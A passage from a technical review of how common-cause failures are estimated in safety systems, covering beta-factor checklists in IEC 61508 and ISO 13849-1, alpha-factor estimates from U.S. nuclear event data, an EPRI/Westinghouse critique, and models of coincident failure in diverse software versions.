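The scales differ, so only the balance within each row can be compared, and only roughly. Humphreys gives separation a third more weight than diversity, ISO 13849-1 gives diversity a third more weight than separation, and the 2024 proposal weights them equally. Some of this variation may be justified. For instance, the two channels of a machine often have to share a small cabinet, which limits what separation can achieve. But without the reasoning behind the points, nobody can tell whether the weights differ because the industries do or because the committees had different opinions.

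The schemes disagree on which measures count as diversity and which as separation. ISO 13849-1 counts using different manufacturers as diversity. The 70-question list includes it under both, so a designer who uses two manufacturers can get credit twice.

The checklists differ most in how much credit they give to human factors. Humphreys assigns 29% of the total weight to operator interaction and safety culture. ISO 13849-1 gives 5 points for training and none for operating or maintenance procedures, and IEC 62061 has no factor for procedures either. By Rausand and Lundteigen's count, 20 of the 37 questions in IEC 61508 concern physical design and 10 concern human matters. Govardhan Rao compared the IEC 61508 defences with historical safety data from railways and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures. At least for railways, Humphreys' emphasis seems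 more accurate than that of the later standards.

### When diversity causes mistakes

Every scheme in the table treats diversity as a benefit, but it can also make maintenance harder. Hauge and colleagues explain that when a plant has more types of device, technicians may go longer without working on any one type and become less familiar with it. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some sectors avoid diversity for this reason and because it adds complexity. A checklist that gives high credit for diversity does not suit those sectors well.

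Hauge and colleagues still think diversity is important for some equipment. The level in a vessel is hard to measure when the liquid's density and composition keep changing, and conditions that cause an error in one instrument will affect every instrument that uses the same measuring principle. Using a second principle is then worth the extra training. Valves and pressure transmitters perform more consistently across operating conditions, so diversity helps less. This suggests that the credit should depend on the type of equipment, but Humphreys' table gives the same 1,794 points to a pair of level gauges and a pair of valves.

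An assessor can account for the drawback of diversity by giving operator interaction a worse letter grade. Lowering the grade from C to B adds 548 points, less than a third of what full diversity removes. Lowering it to A adds 2,827 points, which is more than full diversity removes.

Many of the extra mistakes will affect only one device, though. If a technician misreads an unfamiliar manual and leaves one transmitter isolated, the failure rate λ rises but the number of shared failures doesn't. Even if shared failures rose in proportion to λ, a diverse pair in a well-run plant could still be better than an identical one after a considerable rise in λ. The pair of transmitters from the first section has 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour and is tested annually. If Humphreys' other seven factors are at C, λ would have to double before a diverse pair was no better than an identical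 one. If the other seven are at A, an increase of 13% would be enough.

### Channels with different failure rates

Diversity also makes β ambiguous when the devices have different failure rates. Suppose a designer pairs a transmitter with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour with a pressure switch with 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a checklist gives a β of 5%. The common-cause failure rate is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the analyst applies β to the transmitter, or 10⁻⁷ if the analyst applies it to the switch. But a shared failure disables both devices, so its rate must be the same for each. With annual tests, the common-cause part of the PFD is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ or 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, depending on which device the analyst uses. Shorthill and colleagues note this limitation in their own model, which works properly only for components with identical failure probabilities.

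Rausand and Lundteigen describe a common remedy, which is to use the geometric mean of the failure rates. For this pair the mean is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a shared failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and a common-cause PFD of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The geometric mean is exact for independent failures of a 1oo2 pair, because the probability that both devices are down depends on the product of their rates, but it is a compromise for shared failures. Here it implies that 10% of the transmitter's failures are shared but only 2.5% of the switch's.

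Rausand and Lundteigen consider the method adequate if the rates are of the same order of magnitude, and warn that it may otherwise give unrealistic results. If one rate is more than 1/β² times the other, which is 400 times at a β of 5%, the calculated rate of shared failures exceeds the better device's total failure rate, which is impossible. The rates of ordinary sensors differ by far less. *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025) uses rates, based on an offshore reliability handbook, of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for an analogue sensor, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for a mechanical switch and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for a digital transmitter. With these rates, changing which device the calculation starts from changes the result by less than half.

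Channels can also differ in what they share. For example, three transmitters might have the same maintenance crew, while only two of them sense the pressure through the same tap. Shorthill and colleagues use a model by Kančev and Čepin that gives each group with a shared coupling factor its own β. An analyst might assign 2% to the crew and 3% to the tap. Under 1oo3 voting, only the crew's errors can defeat the system, so the total is 2%. Under 2oo3 voting, either cause can, so the total is 5%. Separating the third transmitter therefore earns credit under 1oo3 but not under 2oo3, a difference that a single score for separation can't reflect. The model still requires equal failure rates, and if the group values add up to more than 100%, the analyst has to scale them down.

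Nero proposes a separate β for every channel. The analyst starts from a baseline, such as 5%, and multiplies it by factors for technology, environment and maturity of the design. In one example this gives 4% for a mechanical switch, 8% for a digital transmitter and 5% for an analogue sensor. Nero interprets each value, βᵢ, as the probability that channel i fails when a common-cause event occurs, and assumes that the channels then respond independently. For 2oo3 voting, the system's effective β is the probability that at least two channels fail:

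β₁β₂(1 − β₃) + β₁β₃(1 − β₂) + β₂β₃(1 − β₁) + β₁β₂β₃

This comes to 0.89%, compared with 0.93% if all three channels have the average value of 5.67%. The reduction is 4% here and reaches 28% in an example with twelve channels. The input values are synthetic, and Nero describes the multipliers as proposals without empirical validation.

The reductions come mostly from arithmetic, because two unequal numbers have a smaller product than two equal numbers with the same average. For example, 4% times 8% is 0.32%, while 6% times 6% is 0.36%. Two sensors that work on entirely different principles but have the same βᵢ would therefore get no credit for their diversity.

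More seriously, the formula confuses two quantities. An ordinary β is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. The formula uses it as the probability that a channel fails when a common cause strikes, which is 100% in Fleming's model. This makes shared failures look much rarer than they are. For three identical channels with a β of 5%, Nero's method puts the rate of shared failures that defeat a 2oo3 system at about 2.2% of one channel's failure rate, while Annex D, with its modifier of 1.5, puts it at 7.5%. Nero states that the formula is not a restatement of the Annex D procedure and has no approval under the standard.

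The same equation would extend the shock model in IEC 61508 by giving each channel a different probability of failure. The analyst would then also need to know how often shocks occur and how often each type of device survives them, which a checklist score does not provide.

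## How nuclear risk assessment estimates common-cause failure from recorded events

Nuclear analysts use records of past failures to estimate how often shared failures occur and how many components each one disables. The American records go back to 1980, and before then analysts had almost no such records to use.

### The Reactor Safety Study's estimate

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had very little data on what it called common-mode failures, so it used lower and upper bounds on the probability that two components both fail. If one failure never makes the other less likely, the lower bound is the product of the components' separate failure probabilities. The upper bound is the probability that the more reliable component fails. Where the study had no better estimate, it used the geometric mean of the two bounds.

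For the pair of transmitters in the first section, each with a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³, the limits are 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.4 × 10⁻³. Their geometric mean is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Fleming's model gives the same value with a β of about 6%.

The figure is plausible, but the calculation used no information about the pressure taps, the cabinets or the technicians. For identical pairs, the method implies a β of roughly the square root of the PFD. If a manufacturer reduced the transmitter's PFD by a factor of 100, β would fall by a factor of 10, although better electronics would not stop a technician from miscalibrating both transmitters. Joel Yellin complained at the time that the procedure had little validity, and his complaint was fair. The limits are sound, but the analysts had no evidence that the true value lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

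### The case for counting

Shared failures are rare at any one plant, but a whole industry has many of them. The United States has had about a hundred power reactors, each with many redundant pumps, valves and generators. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists 405 common-cause events at these reactors from 1997 to 2020. In 69 of them, every component in the redundant group failed completely.

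Someone who doubts an estimate based on these events can look up the reports behind it and dispute a particular one, but the points for designer training in IEC 61508 have no such reports to check. An estimate from events also comes with an uncertainty range that narrows as evidence accumulates, whereas a checklist gives 5% or 10% with no indication of how wrong it might be. Counting events can reveal large differences between types of equipment that a general checklist would treat alike.

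Idaho National Laboratory maintains the American database for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs a counterpart, the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange, which gives analysts in countries with few reactors more events to learn from.

### Groups of three or more

Fleming assumed that a shared cause disables every copy. This is true by definition for pairs, except when a component is only degraded, but the assumption works badly for larger groups. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, counted events from 1997 to 2015 by group size. In groups of two, 34 of 61 events were complete failures, but in groups of four only 2 of 63 were. An analyst who used β alone for four generators would greatly overstate the chance of losing all of them.

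The Multiple Greek Letter model keeps β and adds a parameter for each further component. β is now the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with at least one other component. Of those shared failures, a fraction γ involves at least two others, and of those, a fraction δ involves at least three. Let Q be the total failure probability of one component in a group of three, and let Qₖ be the probability that a shared cause disables a specific set of k components (for k = 1, a component fails alone). Then:

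Q₁ = (1 − β)Q

Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q

Q₃ = βγQ

The formula includes the ½ because each component belongs to two pairs. If β is 5% and γ is 30%, a shared cause disables all three components with probability 0.015Q and any specific pair with probability 0.0175Q. Under 1oo3 voting, only the triple failure disables the system. Under 2oo3 voting, the failure of any of the three pairs also disables it, so the total probability is 0.0675Q. Setting γ to 1 gives Fleming's model.

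The Greek letters are fractions of component failures, but plants report events, and one event may include several component failures. The alpha-factor model therefore starts from events. If nₖ is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k components in a group of m, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

If 1,000 failure events in groups of three components include 970 single, 20 double and 10 triple failures, α₁ is 0.97, α₂ is 0.02 and α₃ is 0.01. The alpha factors add up to 1. American nuclear risk assessments mostly use the alpha factor model or the multiple Greek letter model.

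### One alpha factor, two betas

The laboratory's generic estimate for a pair is α₂ = 0.0205, which means that about 2% of failure events disable both components. To convert this into a β, an analyst also has to know how technicians test the pair. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give two formulas. In non-staggered testing, technicians test all the components together:

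Qₖ = k / C(m − 1, k − 1) × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q, where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

In staggered testing, they test one component at a time, at evenly spaced intervals, and test the others immediately if it has failed:

Qₖ = 1 / C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ × Q

C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k components that include a given component. For a pair it is 1, and β is Q₂/Q. The two results are:

- non-staggered: β = 2 × 0.0205 / (0.9795 + 2 × 0.0205) = 4.02%
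- staggered: β = 2.05%

An invented example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that at any test a component has a 1% chance of having failed alone and a 0.1% chance of having failed together with its twin. If technicians test both components on 10,000 occasions, they find about 200 single failures and 10 double ones. If they test only one component on each occasion, they find about 100 single failures and 10 double ones, because testing either component reveals a shared failure. The true β is 9.1% in both cases, but double failures make up 4.8% of the events under joint testing and 9.1% under staggered testing. A given share of double failures therefore implies a β about twice as high under joint testing as under staggered testing.

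For the transmitters, the common-cause part of the PFD would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with the higher β and 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ with the lower one. Choosing the wrong formula therefore causes about as large an error as being off by one band in the IEC 61508 table.

The 61508 Association's formula for staggered testing halves the common-cause term for a pair and leaves β unchanged. For failures that build up unnoticed between tests, this halving and the 2% figure account for the same benefit, so an analyst who applied both would count it twice.

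### From a failure report to an impact vector

The laboratory's analysts search two main sources, the industry's equipment failure reports and the event reports that plant operators must send to the NRC. They record a common-cause event if it meets four criteria, which Ma and Kvarfordt set out:

- Two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or are degraded.
- The failures come close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
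- They have a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes the rest of the group to it.
- No equipment outside the components' defined boundary caused them.

Many reports describe events that are hard to classify as single or multiple failures. One pump may have failed while the other two were worn but still running, or two valves may have failed three weeks apart. Analysts therefore give each event an impact vector, which lists how much the event counts as a single failure, a double failure and so on. For a group of three pumps, the vector is [0, 0, 1] if all three fail at once from one cause and [0, 1, 0] if only two do.

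For components that are only degraded, Ma and Kvarfordt give the example [0.81, 0.18, 0.01]. These numbers fit an event in which one component failed and each of the other two had a 10% chance of failing. The chance that neither of those two failed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, that exactly one failed is 0.18, and that both failed is 0.01.

Two further factors reflect how close together the failures were and how sure the analyst is that they had the same cause. One event from 1998, in a group of two, has the vector [1.8, 0.1]. The first entry is the number of single failures, where a 90% weight on two separate failures gives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The second is the remaining 10% weight on one double failure.

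Two analysts check each event, a risk analyst reviews the results for consistency, and experts from outside the laboratory make a final review. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 study of priors that analysts can still interpret the same report differently. Counting events therefore involves judgement, but each judgement concerns a specific event and a second reader can check it against the written report, whereas assessors using a checklist judge a whole design before anything has gone wrong.

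### Borrowing events from other group sizes

Few plants have exactly the group of components that an analyst wants to model, so the laboratory converts every event to every group size. Converting to a smaller group only requires counting combinations of components. Suppose a shared cause disabled two of four pumps. If the plant had installed only two of the four, there is a 1/6 chance that both would have failed, a 4/6 chance that one would have, and a 1/6 chance that neither would have.

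Converting recorded events to a larger group requires a guess about components that did not exist. The laboratory assumes that a shared cause would have disabled each extra component with probability ρ, the same quantity as p in the shock model of IEC 61508. A failure of both components in a pair then counts as ρ triple failures in a group of three and ρ² quadruple failures in a group of four. Until 2003 the recommended value of ρ was 0.85, and since then it has been 0.5. The change reduced the quadruple count for each such event from 0.72 to 0.25 without any new information about the event.

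Ma and colleagues also found errors in the published conversion formulas. For example, the formula for converting from pairs to groups of four omits a factor of 6/5, which accounts for shared failures that would have affected only the two extra components.

This conversion seemed to create too many complete failures, so the laboratory estimates their number separately. It fits a smooth curve to the share of events that are complete failures at each group size and uses the curve instead of the recorded numbers. This makes little difference for pairs, where the curve gives 31.1 complete failures and plants recorded 34. For groups of four, the curve gives 10.8 and plants recorded 2. The generic α₄ for a group of four is 0.25%, but it would be about 0.10% with the recorded number. More than half of the estimated probability of losing all four components therefore comes from using the curve instead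 of the recorded number. The 2021 study lists the choice of curve among its open questions.

The generic α₂ for pairs is on firmer ground. The laboratory's analysts calculated it as follows:

1. They found 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures from 1997 to 2015, leaving out instruments and valves whose settings had merely drifted.
2. The average group in these events had 5.23 components. A pair would have had 2/5.23 as many independent failures, which is 2,865.
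3. Partial events, converted to pairs, added 116 single failures and 31.2 double ones.
4. Complete events added the 31.1 double failures from the curve.
5. The double failures came to 62.3 out of 3,042 events, so α₂ is 0.0205.

Earlier versions of this estimate varied a good deal:

| Data | Generic α₂ for a pair |
|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 4.70% |
| 1985–2003 | 3.09% |
| 1991–2005 | 4.06% |
| 1991–2007 | 2.57% |
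| 1995–2005 | 1.75% |
| 1997–2015 | 2.05% |

Changes in method or coding probably account for much of the drop from 4.06% to 2.57%, because two extra years of data can hardly explain it. Ma and colleagues also found that the laboratory's published updates printed 2.57% from 2007 onwards, but its software never used that value and kept using 4.06% until at least the 2015 update.

### Updating the generic estimate

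Analysts use the generic α₂ as a prior, a starting estimate that they revise with data on the component they are assessing. They express it as a beta distribution (a standard distribution for fractions, unrelated to the beta factor) with parameters 0.469 and 22.4 and a mean of 0.469 / (0.469 + 22.4), or 0.0205. The prior has the same influence as a record of 0.469 double failures and 22.4 single ones, so it has little effect when the component has a long failure record.

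Electric pumps that fail to start make a good example, because they have one of the longer records. From 2006 to 2020, American plants reported about 340 independent failures of this kind and four common-cause events. After conversion to pairs, the record comes to about 145 single failures and 1.35 double ones, since not all of the four events were clear double failures. Adding these to the prior gives:

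α₂ = (0.469 + 1.35) / (22.4 + 0.469 + 145 + 1.35) = 1.08%

The pump data alone would give 0.92%, so the prior raises the estimate slightly. The 90% range runs from 0.17% to 2.6%, a factor of about 15, which is wide for one of the most common components in the industry. An analyst can carry the whole range through the risk calculation to see whether it affects the conclusion.

When the record is short, the prior determines the estimate. Only five American reactors have two or more turbine-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply fails. From 2006 to 2020, these pumps had no common-cause events and no independent failures to start, so their estimated α₂ for failure to start is the prior value, 2.05%.

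The first version of the 2020 update gave 0.57% for the same pumps. This was much too low because the count included 60 single failures at plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure is impossible. Ma and Kvarfordt corrected the mistake in their 2022 revision, and the estimate rose by 263%.

### The latest American estimates

The 2020 update covers 2006 to 2020. Some of its estimates for pairs are in this table, with the β that each implies under the two kinds of testing:

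| Component and failure | α₂ | β, staggered | β, non-staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling screens, blocked in extreme conditions | 15.3% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Service water strainers, blocked in extreme conditions | 8.5% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Auxiliary feedwater air-operated valves, failure to open | 4.8% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| Auxiliary feedwater electric pumps, failure to start | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
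| All electric pumps, failure to start | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Travelling screens are moving filters at the cooling-water intake. A storm can fill the water with debris and block all of them at once, so their high value makes sense. The difference between the last two rows is harder to interpret. The last row includes the auxiliary feedwater pumps and has only four common-cause events, so the higher figure for these pumps is based on at most four events.

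Common-cause events have become much rarer:

| Period | All events per year | Complete failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

This is a tenfold fall in about twenty years. Better maintenance is a likely reason, though reactor closures and changes in reporting could also have contributed. The number of events does not show whether β has fallen, because independent failures may have become rarer too.

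The generic prior also combines data from very different equipment. Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, used the same data from 1997 to 2015 to calculate separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the laboratory and the NRC, reports the results. The priors for pumps, generators and other equipment are about 40–70% lower than the generic one. Those for valves are 20–100% higher, and those for strainers are two to three times higher. The differences usually shrink once analysts add the data for a particular component, but estimates for pumps and generators are still 10–70% lower than with the generic prior.

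Separate priors are more relevant, but each rests on fewer events, because the 268 events that support the generic prior are spread across all five categories. For its priors, the laboratory followed a 2010 method paper that warned analysts against dividing the data too finely and advised them to group similar equipment when events are scarce. Analysts still have to judge how finely to divide the data, which requires knowledge of the equipment as well as the event counts.

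### Splitting events by cause

If a generator fails because a mechanic followed a bad procedure, inspectors want the probability that the same procedure would have disabled the other generators. The NRC uses such probabilities to grade the risk significance of an operator's shortcomings. An ordinary alpha factor averages over causes such as storms, design errors and worn parts. The industry objected that causes with no part in the failure should not affect the grade.

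The causal alpha-factor model calculates a separate alpha factor for each of five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. For cause i,

αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nₜ,ᵢ

where nₖ,ᵢ is the number of events in which cause i disabled exactly k components, and nₜ,ᵢ is the total number of failure events from that cause. If γᵢ is that cause's share of all failure events, the ordinary alpha factor is the weighted average:

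αₖ = γ₁αₖ,₁ + γ₂αₖ,₂ + … + γ₅αₖ,₅

This γ is unrelated to the γ in the Multiple Greek Letter model. After a Bayesian update, the two sides no longer match exactly, so analysts rescale the causal factors.

α₂ varies widely by cause. In the priors that Ma and colleagues calculated in 2021, it is 7.0% for environmental causes, 1.9% for human ones and 0.45% for "other". Environmental causes account for about 8% of failure events in pairs but about 28% of double failures. An inspector who knows that debris or heat caused a failure should therefore worry more about the second component than one who doesn't know the cause.

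For electric pumps that fail to start, the ordinary α₂ is 1.07%, while the causal values are 1.52% for design, 3.47% for environment and 1.94% for human causes. These three can all exceed the ordinary α₂, which is an average across five cause groups, because each value is a fraction of a different total and the other two groups bring the average down.

### The EPRI and Westinghouse review

In July 2026, Wishart and colleagues published a critical review of this method. They work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, and the reactor builder Westinghouse. They cite 434 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020 from the laboratory's feasibility study, but the table of events by period adds up to 405 for the same years.

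Their main objection is that the database allows only one cause per event, while most failures have several. In an example they take from the NRC's coding guide, a maintenance crew fails to seal a pump's control cabinet, a steam leak later makes the room humid, and the pump fails. The database would usually record humidity as the cause, because plant reports often leave out the root cause. This would put the failure in the environmental group, but an inspector assessing the maintenance crew would need it in the human group.

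Analysts also code the same failure differently in different records. Each common-cause event has its own record, and so does each component failure within it. In one event, the main record gives the cause as a construction or installation error, which belongs to the design group, while both component records give an inadequate procedure, which belongs to the human group. Wishart and colleagues list five such mismatches as examples and do not estimate how common they are.

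The low value for "other" causes may also be an artefact. This group includes failures with an unknown cause, for which the database has about 438 independent failures but only two common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues suggest that analysts spend more time finding the cause of a shared failure, or have fuller reports to work from. If so, the 0.45% reflects how thoroughly analysts investigated each type of failure rather than how often these causes produce shared failures. This difference would also raise the causal factors for known causes, because their totals leave out single failures that belong there but were never explained.

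Another objection is that α₂ should not include failures caused by storms and debris. From 2006 to 2020, extreme environmental stress caused 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures, which gives an α₂ of 21.9%, over ten times the generic value. A risk model treats common-cause failures as random events that could follow any initial upset, such as a burst pipe, but debris that blocks the intake often causes the upset itself. Including these events in α₂ overstates the probability that the screens fail after a burst pipe, and leaves out the link between the storm and the loss of cooling. Wishart and colleagues would model them as consequences of the storm, like damage from a fire or flood. This seems right, and it follows the principle that β and alpha factors should cover only the causes that an analyst has not modelled separately. It would also remove the largest values in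 the table of estimates.

The scarcity of data is the most serious problem. Dividing a short record by system, by component and then by five causes leaves many entries with almost no events, and the prior then determines the result. The review measures this with the error factor, which is normally the ratio of a distribution's 95th percentile to its median. For electric pumps that fail to start, the error factor of the ordinary α₂ is about 3. In the causal dataset:

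- about 25% of entries have an error factor above 20
- about 13% have one above 100
- 10% have one above 1,000
- 5% have one above 10,000

Wishart and colleagues consider a parameter undetermined if its error factor is above 20, and recommend leaving such entries out of future datasets. Analysts who still need a value should get it another way, such as by asking experts. The stated uncertainty is useful because it shows which numbers to ignore, but analysts then have to rely on judgement for those entries.

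The ordinary alpha factors have the same problem in large groups. Electric pumps have a fairly long record, but in the 2020 update the alpha factor for all seven pumps failing in a group of seven has a median of about 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is an error factor of about 700.

The review proposes four new groups of causes (design, component, maintenance and operations) and would let analysts divide an event between them. A pump that wore out because nobody inspected it could count as half a component failure and half a maintenance failure. This would fit the facts better, but analysts would have to reclassify every failure in the database and make an additional judgement about how to divide each event.

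### The laboratory's position

Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC presented their own paper at the same conference, in which Ma and colleagues concede much of the criticism of causal alpha factors. They still regard the causal model as a natural extension of the ordinary one, since its factors average to the same total, and believe it could better describe the risk from a specific shortcoming. But they acknowledge that the database's causes often do not match the shortcomings inspectors have to assess, and that the causal factors combine data from dissimilar components. They recommend the component-specific priors instead, both for the standard risk models and for assessing individual events. They are still considering whether to use causal factors in the future but plan no further research on them.

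The two groups differ more over what to do with the remaining data. Wishart and colleagues would remove events caused by extreme conditions and would consider dropping separate entries for individual systems. They also want to remove failures in which a setting has drifted out of tolerance, which make up 53 of the 164 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020. The laboratory already leaves these failures out of its estimates but still counts them in its general statistics. Ma and colleagues instead want to separate the data by component type and study whether a shared cause can affect generators and pumps at neighbouring reactors on one site.

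Both approaches will have fewer events to use. The laboratory planned its next update for 2026, with data from 2011 to 2025, which would drop five of the current period's years with more events. From 2012 to 2020, American plants recorded only 57 common-cause events of all kinds, and seven complete failures. Ma and colleagues call the decline one of the biggest challenges for future estimates and write that analysts may need a new method. A longer period would provide more events, but the laboratory has repeatedly moved its start date later because operators no longer run plants the way they did when the older events occurred.

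## The case against a beta factor for design faults

Scored checklists and event counts are different ways to estimate β, but both rely on it being a fairly stable property of a redundant group. Critics reject this assumption for design faults, because two channels with such faults fail together only when the plant produces an input that both handle wrongly. No checklist covers those inputs, and failures of other systems are little help in estimating how common they are.

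The critics accept that design faults can be treated probabilistically. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, the word "systematic" describes only how a fault shows itself. Nobody can predict when the inputs that trigger it will arrive, so the failures occur at random, and a program has a PFD just as a transmitter does. The critics dispute whether multiplying the PFD of one program by β gives the PFD of a redundant pair.

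### Identical copies of a program

If two copies of a program receive exactly the same inputs, they fail on the same ones, and β is 100%. Real copies often receive slightly different inputs, because they read different sensors or run a few milliseconds apart, so one copy sometimes works when the other fails. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely connected machines and survived 82% of the failures that software caused. In an experiment they also describe, researchers repeated a failed calculation with a slightly different input, and the probability that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

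The β of an identical pair therefore depends on the fault. A fault that affects a single temperature reading will rarely make both copies fail, while one that affects every reading below −20 °C nearly always will. Engineers don't know which kind of fault they have until they find it, and then they correct it.

These corrections also make past failures poor predictors of future ones. When a pump wears out, a technician fits a new part that will wear similarly, so old pump failures are relevant to future ones. When programmers remove a software fault, its failures stop, but the change may introduce another fault. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the conservative course is to treat the corrected program as new and count only its operation since the correction. A database of software failures, built like the one nuclear analysts keep for pumps, would mostly list faults that programmers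 had already removed.

### Separate teams and difficult inputs

A designer can try to avoid identical faults by having separate teams each write a version of the software from one specification, a method known as N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why these versions generally will not fail independently, as the method's early supporters had expected them to, even if the teams never communicate.

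Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that teams might write for a given task. For an input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of these programs that fail on it, so that θ measures the difficulty of the input. A program picked at random fails on x with probability θ(x), and two programs picked separately both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives:

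P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the result for independent failures. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so if difficulty varies at all, the versions will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, which makes the other version more likely to fail too.

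Suppose that θ is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest:

- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 demands.
- Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.
- If failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.001², or once in a million demands.

The pair is only ten times as reliable as one version, which corresponds to a β of 10%. But that β comes entirely from the assumed pattern of difficulty. Other patterns give the same single-version reliability and very different values of β:

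| Share of inputs that are difficult | θ for those inputs | One version fails | Both fail | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

An assessor could not determine which row applies by inspecting the teams' training, tools and isolation. That would require running many separately written programs on the same inputs, and nobody writes that many for a real project.

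The equivalent β also changes with the conditions of use. In a hypothetical population of programs, half mishandle a sensor dropout and 2% mishandle a fast pressure rise. At one plant, dropouts make up 0.1% of demands and fast rises 2.5%, which gives a β of 26%. At a second plant, dropouts are ten times rarer and β for the same population is about 6%, so even an accurate β from the first plant would be wrong there.

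Eckhardt and Lee doubted that the single "correlation" factor an earlier model had used for coincident failures could capture a probability that varies from input to input. The same objection applies to β, which is also a single number.

They also calculated failure probabilities under majority voting. In one of their invented examples, a single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Five versions would bring this below 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others. Adding versions can also make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on a particular input, a single version has a 60% chance of failing on it, while a majority vote of three has a 64.8% chance.

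These results are averages over all the programs that teams might write. A particular pair of programs could fail on exactly the same inputs or have no failing inputs in common.

Littlewood and colleagues note that researchers have applied the same model to hardware, with stress levels in place of difficult inputs. This weakens the claim that design faults need wholly separate treatment. If the temperature varies, two pumps that fail independently at any given temperature will still fail together more often than if their failures were independent overall. The practical difference is that analysts can observe hundreds of similar pumps for decades and estimate the average effect, whereas there may be only one or two programs comparable to a given protection program.

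### Teams that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function:

P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

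A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are difficult under method A are easy under method B, and vice versa, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

The difficult 1% of inputs in the earlier example could be divided into two equal halves. For method A, θ would be 0.2 on the first half and 0 on the second, and for method B it would be the reverse. Each version would still fail once in 1,000 demands. Two A versions would fail together once in 5,000 demands, but an A version and a B version would never fail together.

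Smaller differences between the methods help much less. If θ is 0.15 and 0.05 for the two halves of the difficult inputs under method A, and the reverse under B, a mixed pair fails 7.5 times in 100,000 demands and a pair of A versions 12.5 times. Using both methods removes 40% of the joint failures, but the mixed pair still fails 75 times as often as independence predicts. Since 99% of inputs are easy under both methods, a mixed pair can fail less often than independence predicts only if the methods share almost no difficult inputs.

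Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the case was contrived and they needed 42 programs to detect the covariance. The theory does support diversity as a design choice. If any one of five versions is enough for the system to work, and three equally good methods are available, it is better to split the versions two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one. 2oo3 voting has no such simple rule, and some combinations of different methods do worse than three versions from one method. A checklist that awards the same points for diversity under any voting arrangement would not account for this difference.

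There is also a use for partial knowledge of the inputs. An assessor can divide demands into classes, test each version on each class, and calculate

Σ P(A fails | class i) × P(B fails | class i) × P(class i)

Littlewood and colleagues use the term "claim limit" for the joint PFD calculated by assuming that the versions fail independently within each class. The true value is likely to be higher, because the versions probably share some difficult inputs within a class too, so a regulator can reject any claim below the limit. If each version fails on a tenth of the demands in a class that makes up 1% of all demands, the limit is 10⁻⁴, however well the teams score for diversity. The method needs many failures or very long tests to give useful numbers, but it does take the inputs into account.

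### Twenty-seven versions of one program

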